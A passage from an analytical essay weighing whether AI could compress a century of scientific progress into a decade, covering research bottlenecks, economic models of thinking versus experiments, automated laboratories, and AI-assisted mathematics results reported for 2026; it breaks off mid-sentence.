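Economists talk about the returns to labour or land, and Amodei thinks people should ask the same question about intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for mice to grow old gains little from more geniuses. He names several things that can run short in this way:

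- **The speed of the physical world.** Growing bacteria can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies of people years or decades.
- **Data.** Biologists have huge amounts, but little that separates the effect they care about from thousands of others.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** The chemistry of the human body is so interconnected that it is hard to change one part predictably.
- **Human constraints.** Clinical trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, some of which he considers unnecessary.
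- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can send a signal faster than light.

Amodei expects all of these limits except physical laws to weaken with time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or it might help to design a better collider. Progress would then be slow at first and speed up as AI found ways around the obstacles.

He thinks a shortage of talent limits the discovery of new biological tools more than slow experiments do, and he gives three reasons. The same few people make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill. Many of the projects were small and unfashionable, so money wasn't the main obstacle. And most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

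This evidence is weaker than it looks. Successful scientists also get better laboratories and students, which would help them succeed again even if they were no more talented than their peers. Amodei's main example, the 25 years between the discovery of the CRISPR sequences in bacteria and their use for editing genes, included a lot of necessary laboratory work. Biologists noticed only in 2005 that parts of these sequences matched the genes of viruses. Even a genius couldn't have noticed this in 1987, because hardly anyone had sequenced the relevant viruses. Another group then had to show that the sequences protect bacteria from infection, which it did in 2007. Better thinking would have saved some of the 25 years, but probably not most of them.

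Amodei's argument about clinical trials is stronger. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a huge study can distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If AI finds drugs that work very well, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish, which leaves time for several attempts within a decade.

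Human schedules also delayed the vaccines. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, American regulators had to give 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine, and held it almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. Drugs against ageing are harder to test quickly because their effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for better animal models and simulations, but scientists would have to check that these predict what happens in people, and the first such check would be slow.

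A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei assumes AI will stay only slightly cleverer than the best people for five to ten years. Amodei replies in a footnote that AI will keep improving, but extra intelligence will matter less and less. That seems right for experiments that take a fixed time. A much cleverer AI might need three rounds of experiments where a clever one needs ten, but it couldn't make cells divide faster.

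### More ideas than tests

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, ideas will arrive faster than scientists can test them, and the bottleneck will move to the later stages of research. If AI saved a scientist seven hours of a 45-hour week, the scientist could do the same work about 18% faster, but cells would still grow at their usual speed.

Progress could speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows, if scientists or AI systems can tell good ideas from bad ones. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises its supply from ten a month to a hundred, untested ideas will pile up, but the laboratory can pick the best ten of the hundred to test.

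AI has so far helped the drug industry much more with paperwork than with lab work. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and reports, while 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

AI can already do some of the earlier steps quickly. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, which identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin and a similar system from Google DeepMind did in hours what would normally take a team weeks or months of reading, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. But finding a candidate treatment is only the start of a process like imatinib's. If the rest takes eight years, saving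 three months shortens the whole process by about 3%.

According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders and policymakers is how to validate AI-generated ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove the validation bottleneck. It suggests that, in the short term, human experts could use their knowledge of the laboratory to reject weak proposals before anyone spends money on testing them.

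### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation. In their model, the tasks that people still do can hold back growth across the whole economy, however productive machines become at everything else. But growth can explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

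*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the remaining tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The same reasoning applies to thinking and experiments. Let T be the amount of thinking that goes into research and E the amount of physical work, including equipment, with both set to 1 today. Effective research effort R is then

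R = [0.7 × T^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.3 × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights come from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who cite American data showing that about 70% of research spending goes on labour. The number σ (sigma), called the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily thinking can replace experiments. If σ is below 1, some physical work is always necessary, and even unlimited thinking can raise R only to

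(1/0.3)^(σ/(1−σ))

This is 3.3 when σ is 0.5 and 37 when σ is 0.75. In the first case, the formula becomes 1/(0.3 + 0.7/T), which is the same as the slow-step calculation with 30% of the time impossible to shorten.

The table applies these limits to the idea production function used earlier, with the usual allowances for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes unlimited thinking is available from the first day and physical work grows by its usual 4% a year.

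| σ | Largest rise in effective research effort | Speed of progress at first | Years of normal progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold | 1.5 times normal | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 2.5 times normal | 21 |
| 0.75 | 37-fold | 15 times normal | 61 |

None of these decades produces a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a different answer because they set σ to 1, where enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. They find that a tenfold speed-up then takes only 3.7 times as much thinking as it would without physical limits. By their formula, their conservative scenario still yields about 170 years of progress in a decade, compared with 280 if physical work didn't matter.

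The forecast depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for research over anything close to the relevant range. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks across the economy and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily machines and workers replace each other. Research could well be more flexible, especially over several years, because researchers look for new ways to do things. But the 30% weight on physical work is probably too low, because the calculation counts the wages of a technician who spends all day at the bench as thinking.

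Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to the whole economy. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, roughly all the thinking that people are now paid for, total output would rise to 1.5 times its current level with σ at 0.5 and 3.4 times with σ at 0.75. In their simulations of the future, which set σ at 0.3, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and machines can eventually do every task, incomes become infinite around 2060.

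These simulations rest on shaky measurements, since the authors asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks the economy had automated in each period. Halving its estimates changes some of the results a lot. The simulations also assume that AI follows one of two historical patterns. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but argues for at least 30% because automation will come sooner than the simulations assume. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks.

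But many of the economy's weak links have little to do with discovery. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten and looking after a patient with dementia at night. A shortage of kindergarten teachers might hold down national income, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from finding a new drug. Knowledge could therefore grow much faster than the economy, which is another reason to be careful about using economic output to measure intellectual progress.

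### Can thinking replace experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to the argument that slow experiments will hold back progress. The first is that total progress is an average over fields, so even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could supply a century of progress in a decade.

If the fast fields account for 30% of normal progress and the rest doesn't speed up, the fast fields must speed up 31-fold to raise the average to tenfold. That may be possible in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. But averaging works only if people value the extra progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit in a footnote that a field can shrink as it becomes more productive. Farming improved so much that it now makes up less than 1% of the American economy. If AI made theorems almost effortless to produce,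 the thousandth new theorem of the day might be worth very little, and progress measured by value would depend mainly on the slow fields.

Their next suggestion is that simulations and old data can replace many experiments, as they sometimes have in biology. Biologists matched CRISPR sequences to viruses by searching databases. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, while experimenters may need months or years. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent half a century working out. Nobody has a comparable record of how whole human bodies react to new molecules, so it is hard to know whether a simulated patient resembles a real one. AI can probably get many more discoveries out of existing data, but in most fields it would use up the easy ones and then need new measurements.

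Better design is the most convincing of the three. If experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing and planning each experiment. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI could screen out enough failures beforehand that half the drugs entering trials succeeded, trials using the same hospitals and number of patients would yield five times as many new drugs, though each trial would take just as long.

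Experiments also go wrong for avoidable reasons. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) surveyed experts, including a researcher who described a project that spent 12 months trying to optimise the wrong thing. This researcher wasn't sure that human-level AI would have noticed the mistake, and feared that a robotic laboratory running day and night might waste money even faster. Another said that AI couldn't change how long peer reviewers and co-authors take to respond.

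Even good design can't remove the need for repeated rounds of experiments. Scientists run experiments because they don't know what will happen, so some will always give disappointing results. At best, design could perhaps cut ten rounds to two or three, but each of those would take as long as before.

### Robots and factories

The other way to overcome a shortage of experiments is to build more laboratories. Robots could eventually run them and build the factories that make more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion, because the number of workers no longer limits an industry that can build all its own parts.

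New power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could build an equal number of new factories in two years, and three quarters of them were used for this, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years.

Their other estimate starts from the price of a robot. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and can work nearly around the clock, roughly five times the hours of a full-time employee. In a job that pays $50,000 a year, it could do $250,000 worth of work each year. After about $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and repairs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. If the owners spent all the income on more robots, the number of robots could double about every six months.

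The calculation assumes that a robot works as well as a person. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect robot prices to fall about 97.5% if annual production rises from about 10,000 to a billion and prices follow the same pattern as those of solar panels. They also point out that a population of fruit flies, which have brains and limbs, can double its total weight in less than a week. That shows fast replication is physically possible, but a fly grows from sugar and yeast, while a robot needs motors, magnets and computer chips from dozens of industries.

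Under the research formula, with unlimited thinking and σ at 0.5, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires physical research capacity to double about every 13 months. With σ at 0.75, doubling every 26 months is enough. If capacity doubled every two and a half years, as in the factory estimate, the decade would yield about 42 years of progress with σ at 0.5 and 93 years with σ at 0.75. If it doubled every six months, the decade would yield about 260 years of progress even with σ at 0.5.

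Laboratories in 2026 are at a much earlier stage. According to R&D World, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service in March that lets scientists describe an experiment in ordinary language and immediately get a price for running it on its automated equipment. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots transfer liquids and collect data around the clock. Services like these could matter a lot for AI-directed research, since an AI system could order experiments without hiring anyone or setting up a laboratory.

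More equipment helps with experiments that can run side by side. A robotic laboratory could test a million molecules on cells at once, but using a million mice wouldn't make any of them age faster. Several colliders could record more particle collisions than one, but the first results would still have to wait until the first collider was finished.

### Slow adoption and slow science

Even a well-tested discovery can take decades to change what people do, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish better AI methods from useful products and from the adoption of those products, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains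 came only after they redesigned their buildings, rearranged the work and retrained the workers.

This argument is strongest for measures such as DeLong's index, which counts ideas only once people have put them to use, and weaker for knowledge itself. If AI found a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2035 and half the world's hospitals still didn't offer it by 2050, the discovery would date from 2035. Biomedical discoveries also spread better than most, as Amodei notes, because patients and doctors usually adopt new drugs once regulators approve them.

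New organisations can also avoid some of the delay. When factories electrified, old ones had to tear out their shafts and belts, but new ones could use electric motors from the start. An AI company could build a research institute around AI systems without persuading any university to change. It would still depend on regulators, patients and suppliers, who work at the ordinary pace.

In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of papers has grown enormously without a matching rise in progress, so a shortage of papers can't be the problem. Using AI to write more of them would be like adding lanes to a road when the traffic is waiting at a tollbooth. They think progress is limited by how scientists choose problems, check results and come to understand their findings. AI could make this worse if researchers settle for accurate predictions and stop looking for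 explanations. For a long time, for example, astronomers could improve their forecasts by adding more circles to a model with the Earth at its centre. A machine that did this very well might have delayed the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

There is some direct evidence of poor checking. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that one type of mistake, in which information about the right answers leaks into a model's training, affected nearly 300 papers in 17 fields. In most of these papers, the mistake made machine learning look better than it was.

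Whether this would hold back an AI-driven century depends on what AI does. If it only helps people write papers faster, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right, and untested hypotheses will pile up. If AI can also find errors, repeat analyses and explain results, scientists will be able to check and understand more papers as well as write more. AI can do this most easily in fields where a computer can check the whole result. In fields that depend on experiments, someone still has to repeat the experiment, and human scientists can absorb only so many new results a year.

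## What AI did in mathematics and theoretical science in 2026

Mathematics needs no physical experiments, so if abundant thinking can speed up discovery anywhere, it should do so there first. Before May 2026, no language model had settled a well-known open problem. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, though people substantially improved on it within weeks. On 20 November, a mathematician working with AI released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

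### Ten results in three months

The table lists ten of the main results. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI can write proofs that a computer can check at every step.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Open since | Answer | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes: can a smoothly moving fluid reach infinite speed if a smooth outside force acts on it? | 1934 | Yes | Paper and Lean |
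| 6 October | Unique Games: is it infeasible to improve on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems? | 2002 | Yes | Paper and Lean |
| 6 October | L = BPL: do coin flips help a computer that has very little memory? | 1980s | No | Paper |
| 20 November | Riemann: do the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency? | 1859 | Yes | Lean only |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes: can the fluid reach infinite speed with no outside force? | 1934 | Yes | Paper and Lean |
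| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP: is one simple-looking formula far harder to compute than its near twin? | 1979 | Yes | Paper and Lean |
| 24 November | Matrix multiplication: how fast must the work grow with the size of the matrices? | 1969 | As the size to the power 9/4 | Paper and Lean |
| 24 November | Linear programming: is there an efficient method whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have? | 1980s | Yes | Paper |
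| 24 November | Polynomial Hirsch: does a short path of edges join any two corners of a many-dimensional solid? | 1957, in its original form | No | Paper and Lean |
| 2 December | Invariant subspaces: does every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space map some smaller space into itself? | 1930s | No | Paper and Lean |

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof and some of the other results came with Lean certificates. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The conjecture concerns how close a fast algorithm can get to the best answer. Suppose a teacher wants to split a school into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated, and the best split separates 1,000 pairs. The standard fast method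 guarantees a split that separates about 878. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 880 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Airlines use linear programming to find the cheapest schedule that meets all their constraints. The permitted schedules form a solid with thousands of dimensions, and a best one lies at a corner. The oldest practical method moves along the edges from corner to corner. OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path always connects any two corners, so this method can't always be quick, however it chooses its route. On the same day, OpenAI found an efficient method of the kind researchers had wanted since the 1980s. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, called these the two big open problems in her field. Gil Kalai, who also wrote about the disproof in November,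 had proved with Daniel Kleitman in 1992 that the shortest paths can't be very much longer than the conjecture allowed.

The VP ≠ VNP conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Computers can work out determinants quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured that for the permanent, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later that day, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Models of research use the exponent λ to represent this kind of duplication, in which two companies pay for the same discovery.

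The next day's result on matrices surprised Aaronson even more. With the schoolbook method, multiplying two matrices takes eight times as much work when their size doubles. Volker Strassen reduced that factor to seven in 1969, and many researchers believed it could eventually fall to about four. In October, OpenAI found a method that reduces it to about 4.8, and in November it proved that no method can stay below that factor as matrices keep growing. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the central open problem of computer science. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the new method isn't yet faster in practice on matrices of any realistic size.

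The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded linear transformation of the standard infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. A globe's rotation does this in three dimensions, because points on its axis stay on the axis. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found a transformation that has no such subspace, and the proof is five pages long.

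### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations always have solutions in a loose sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth. If they don't, the equations can predict that some of the fluid will reach infinite speed within a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so the equations would no longer describe the fluid.

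OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The energy stays finite because the volume of fast-moving fluid keeps shrinking. If the speed doubles while the volume shrinks eightfold, for example, the core's energy halves. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official statement of the prize problem allows. The hard part was making the terms of the equations cancel so exactly that the force stayed smooth even as those terms grew without limit.

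On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. A model they were training was doing unusually well at mathematics, so they set it to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they sometimes don't.

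One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes could be solved too, so they moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

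The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of text to solve the problem. At 500,000 tokens per working day, the rate that Chan and colleagues used for an AI researcher, that is about a thousand years of work for one person. A dozen mathematicians working full-time since 1934 would have done about as much. By this rough measure, AI needed nearly as much thought as people would have, but finished in four days. It also started with everything people had already published on the subject.

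Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million, or roughly $6,000 for each year of work. This estimate fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

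The result is also relevant to Trammell's objection that only so many researchers can work usefully on one problem at a time. Splitting the agents into groups and sharing their best ideas is an early version of the coordination tools he describes, and it seems to have worked with 10,000 agents. But a much smaller group might also have succeeded, since 100 agents were enough for Euler.

### The dispute over credit

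The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They were working together privately, using AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the day OpenAI announced its proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster published their own proof that a fluid obeying the Euler equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force.

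Alpöge and Buckmaster's method came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained that it builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially until it dominates and the next one can be added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made the method work with a rough outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to extend it to a smooth force.

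Buckmaster says OpenAI took up this approach only after hearing about his unpublished work, and very few other people were trying to solve the prize problem by adding an outside force. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before publication. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but considered this unlikely. According to Live Science, it also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the two months before couldn't have influenced the model. OpenAI recognises that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and says its own proofs differ significantly from theirs.

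Outsiders can't determine what the model learned from whom, but some of the human contribution is undisputed. The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) reports that the AI mainly followed the two Spanish researchers. The rumour also gave OpenAI a reason to think that such problems had become solvable. People then chose which problems to attempt and when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The four days were therefore the last part of a much longer project, and few open problems have had as much preparation.

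### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, but not quite regularly. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while the standard formula predicts about 78,628. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann found that the size of such errors depends on where the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane, equals zero. He thought that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single vertical line, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. If he was right, the formula's errors are as small as they can be.

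AI reached the full result within about four months. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros that provably lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero lies more than 3/8 of a unit from the line. Mathematicians could previously rule out only a region that kept narrowing further up the plane. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that all the zeros lie on the line, and that the same holds for a large family of similar functions.

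Alpöge produced his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis over months of work with Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code with no written paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone reading 20 pages every working day would need 50 years to finish.

Checking the code took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four steps. The volunteers used a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had already examined, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would not settle the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that formal statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people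 in different programming languages, checked every logical step. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved never to accept a false argument.

People can make mistakes that such a process would catch. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems with the proof within hours, according to Torres.

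Few experts had expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof, and that experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### How 2026 compares with earlier mathematics

The Navier–Stokes proof was the second solution to any Millennium problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The first was Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003. Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years before AI helped solve two in eleven weeks. The annual rate for 2026 was therefore about 50 times that of the previous 25 years. This comparison rests on only three solutions, though, and the 2026 rate can't last long because the list had only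 seven problems.

OpenAI's October release, a broader sample, contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. Mowshowitz writes that a single model produced them after trying about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt and an average of three hours' computation for each solution it found. If each family answers about one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven. The release covered 90 of the problems in one ranking of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. If mathematicians normally solve five to ten problems on such a list each year, that is nine to eighteen years of progress.

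Counting prizes gives a similar figure. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had proved October's result on the Riemann zeta function would have won a Fields Medal instantly. The Fields committee awards at most four medals every four years, so if each of the ten results in the table deserved one, they would amount to at least ten years of medals.

Counting papers gives a completely different answer. Mathematicians publish something like 100,000 papers a year, so 722 manuscripts are less than three days' output.

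The higher figures probably overstate how fast mathematics is now moving, because some of these results come from a backlog of famous problems. These had accumulated for more than a century, along with theory that AI could use to solve them. A new model may quickly solve the problems within its reach and leave the rest for later models, but so far later models have arrived quickly. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results on long-standing problems, only two months before the much larger release.

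Standards are rising too. In November, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that a quantum computer questioning an untrusted adviser can learn as much from two messages as from any reasonable number. Aaronson thinks this would have been one of the year's top results in its field as recently as 2025, but in 2026 he had to remind himself that it had happened. Rising standards may partly explain the steadiness Rescher saw in first-rate discoveries.

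### New theory and what people understand

Mathematicians value famous problems partly for the theory people develop while trying to solve them. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody has linked before.

It isn't yet clear whether AI's proof contains either. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that, on a very early look, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in number theory and geometry. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who similarly thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof could be a vast combination of known methods, or it could contain a new idea somewhere in its 17 million lines.

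The evidence of new ideas is better in computer science. In September, the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told AFP that AI still wasn't making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. A month later, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards proving for years. Such proofs use a code to write information so that a quick random test reveals errors. Moshkovitz found a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction in place of the standard ones, and called it "alien craziness". Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the November results share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are many-dimensional tables of numbers. If that is right, AI has started to produce tools that work on more than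 one problem, much as a human research programme does.

AI has proved far more than people have understood. Moshkovitz described the Unique Games paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help, and Aaronson reported at the time that hardly anyone had understood any of the October proofs. Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had understood them. The proof that an unforced fluid obeying the Euler equations can reach infinite speed came first, because it came with a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes paper, which followed a recognisable strategy but still needed to be written up properly, came second, and the Riemann proof came last.

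Experts can understand a proof quickly if it is short enough. Within two weeks of the October release, they had worked through the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The five-page paper on invariant subspaces should be even easier. Aaronson expects the longest proofs to take years to understand. AI may shorten that time, since Moshkovitz got GPT-6 Astra to assemble a clear statement of one step from claims scattered throughout the paper.

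Unread proofs may do harm, whether or not they count as progress. Tao wrote in September that AI had solved Navier–Stokes "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed", and he and 24 other Fields medallists warned in a letter of a possible destructive effect on mathematics. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that by October Tao was worried about young mathematicians, who could lose years of work when AI solves their problem first. If fewer people train as mathematicians as a result, fewer will be able to understand what AI finds.

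### Can AI ask the questions?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, objected in 2025 to Amodei's forecast of a compressed century. In his essay *The Einstein AI Model*, he argued that AI systems resemble excellent students, who answer questions others set. Great scientists ask questions nobody had thought of, often by doubting what everyone else believes, as Copernicus did when he rejected the accepted astronomy and proposed that the Earth moves.

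Wolf's description fits most of what AI did in 2026. People had posed every problem in the table, most of them decades earlier. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 questions and told it that it was meant to solve them even though they were open. At Anthropic, Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude on the way to the Riemann proof.

But Wolf's distinction between asking and answering is less sharp than it looks, because researchers usually answer a hard question by thinking of easier ones that lead to it. Nobody had asked whether a code like the one Moshkovitz found could exist, so some part of OpenAI's system must in effect have raised the question and then answered it. Wolf is right that this differs from deciding which problems are worth a field's attention. But people can make that decision with fairly little effort, since a few mathematicians can set more questions in a week than their whole department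 could answer in a lifetime. Progress could therefore be very fast for a while even if AI never thought of a good question unprompted. It would slow later, when people ran out of questions worth asking or no longer understood the answers well enough to think of new ones.

Ordinary research work gives Wolf more support. In November 2026, Epoch AI had six recent models try tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

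It is striking that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month. This may be partly because the strongest mathematical results came from internal models with far more computing power. The tasks also differ. Lean can reject a wrong proof immediately, so a model can fail thousands of times and still succeed, but nobody has a checker that rejects dull questions or unimportant findings. If this difference is the main reason, AI's success in mathematics should carry over best to fields where a computer or a quick measurement can check the answer.

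### Theoretical physics and protein design

Theoretical physics offers many problems with definite answers. In October, *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra and colleagues, tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. Some of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found the mistakes in the human solutions.

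A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one of these problems, so they are much smaller than the famous problems in mathematics. Someone had also already worked out exactly what to calculate. Still, theorists spend much of their time on such calculations. If a physicist spends half the week on them and AI makes them almost instant, the physicist could do about twice as much work.

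Protein design is less purely theoretical than mathematics. Useful proteins often have to bind to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus, and biologists usually design them with specialised AI models. In November, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a summary of a *Nature* news report.

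An 11% success rate would be terrible for a proof, but it is useful in a laboratory that can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Binding is only a first step towards a working drug.

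## How short the period could be

The window is the shortest period that contains more progress than all the recorded history before it. Its length depends on how fast knowledge grows across fast and slow fields together. AI can settle some questions in mathematics within days, for example, but a new drug still takes years.

"Before it" means everything up to the day the window opens. A window that opened in 2035 would have to contain more progress than the five thousand years up to 2035, including whatever AI discovers in the next nine. Measured by DeLong's index of useful ideas, the two versions of the condition are

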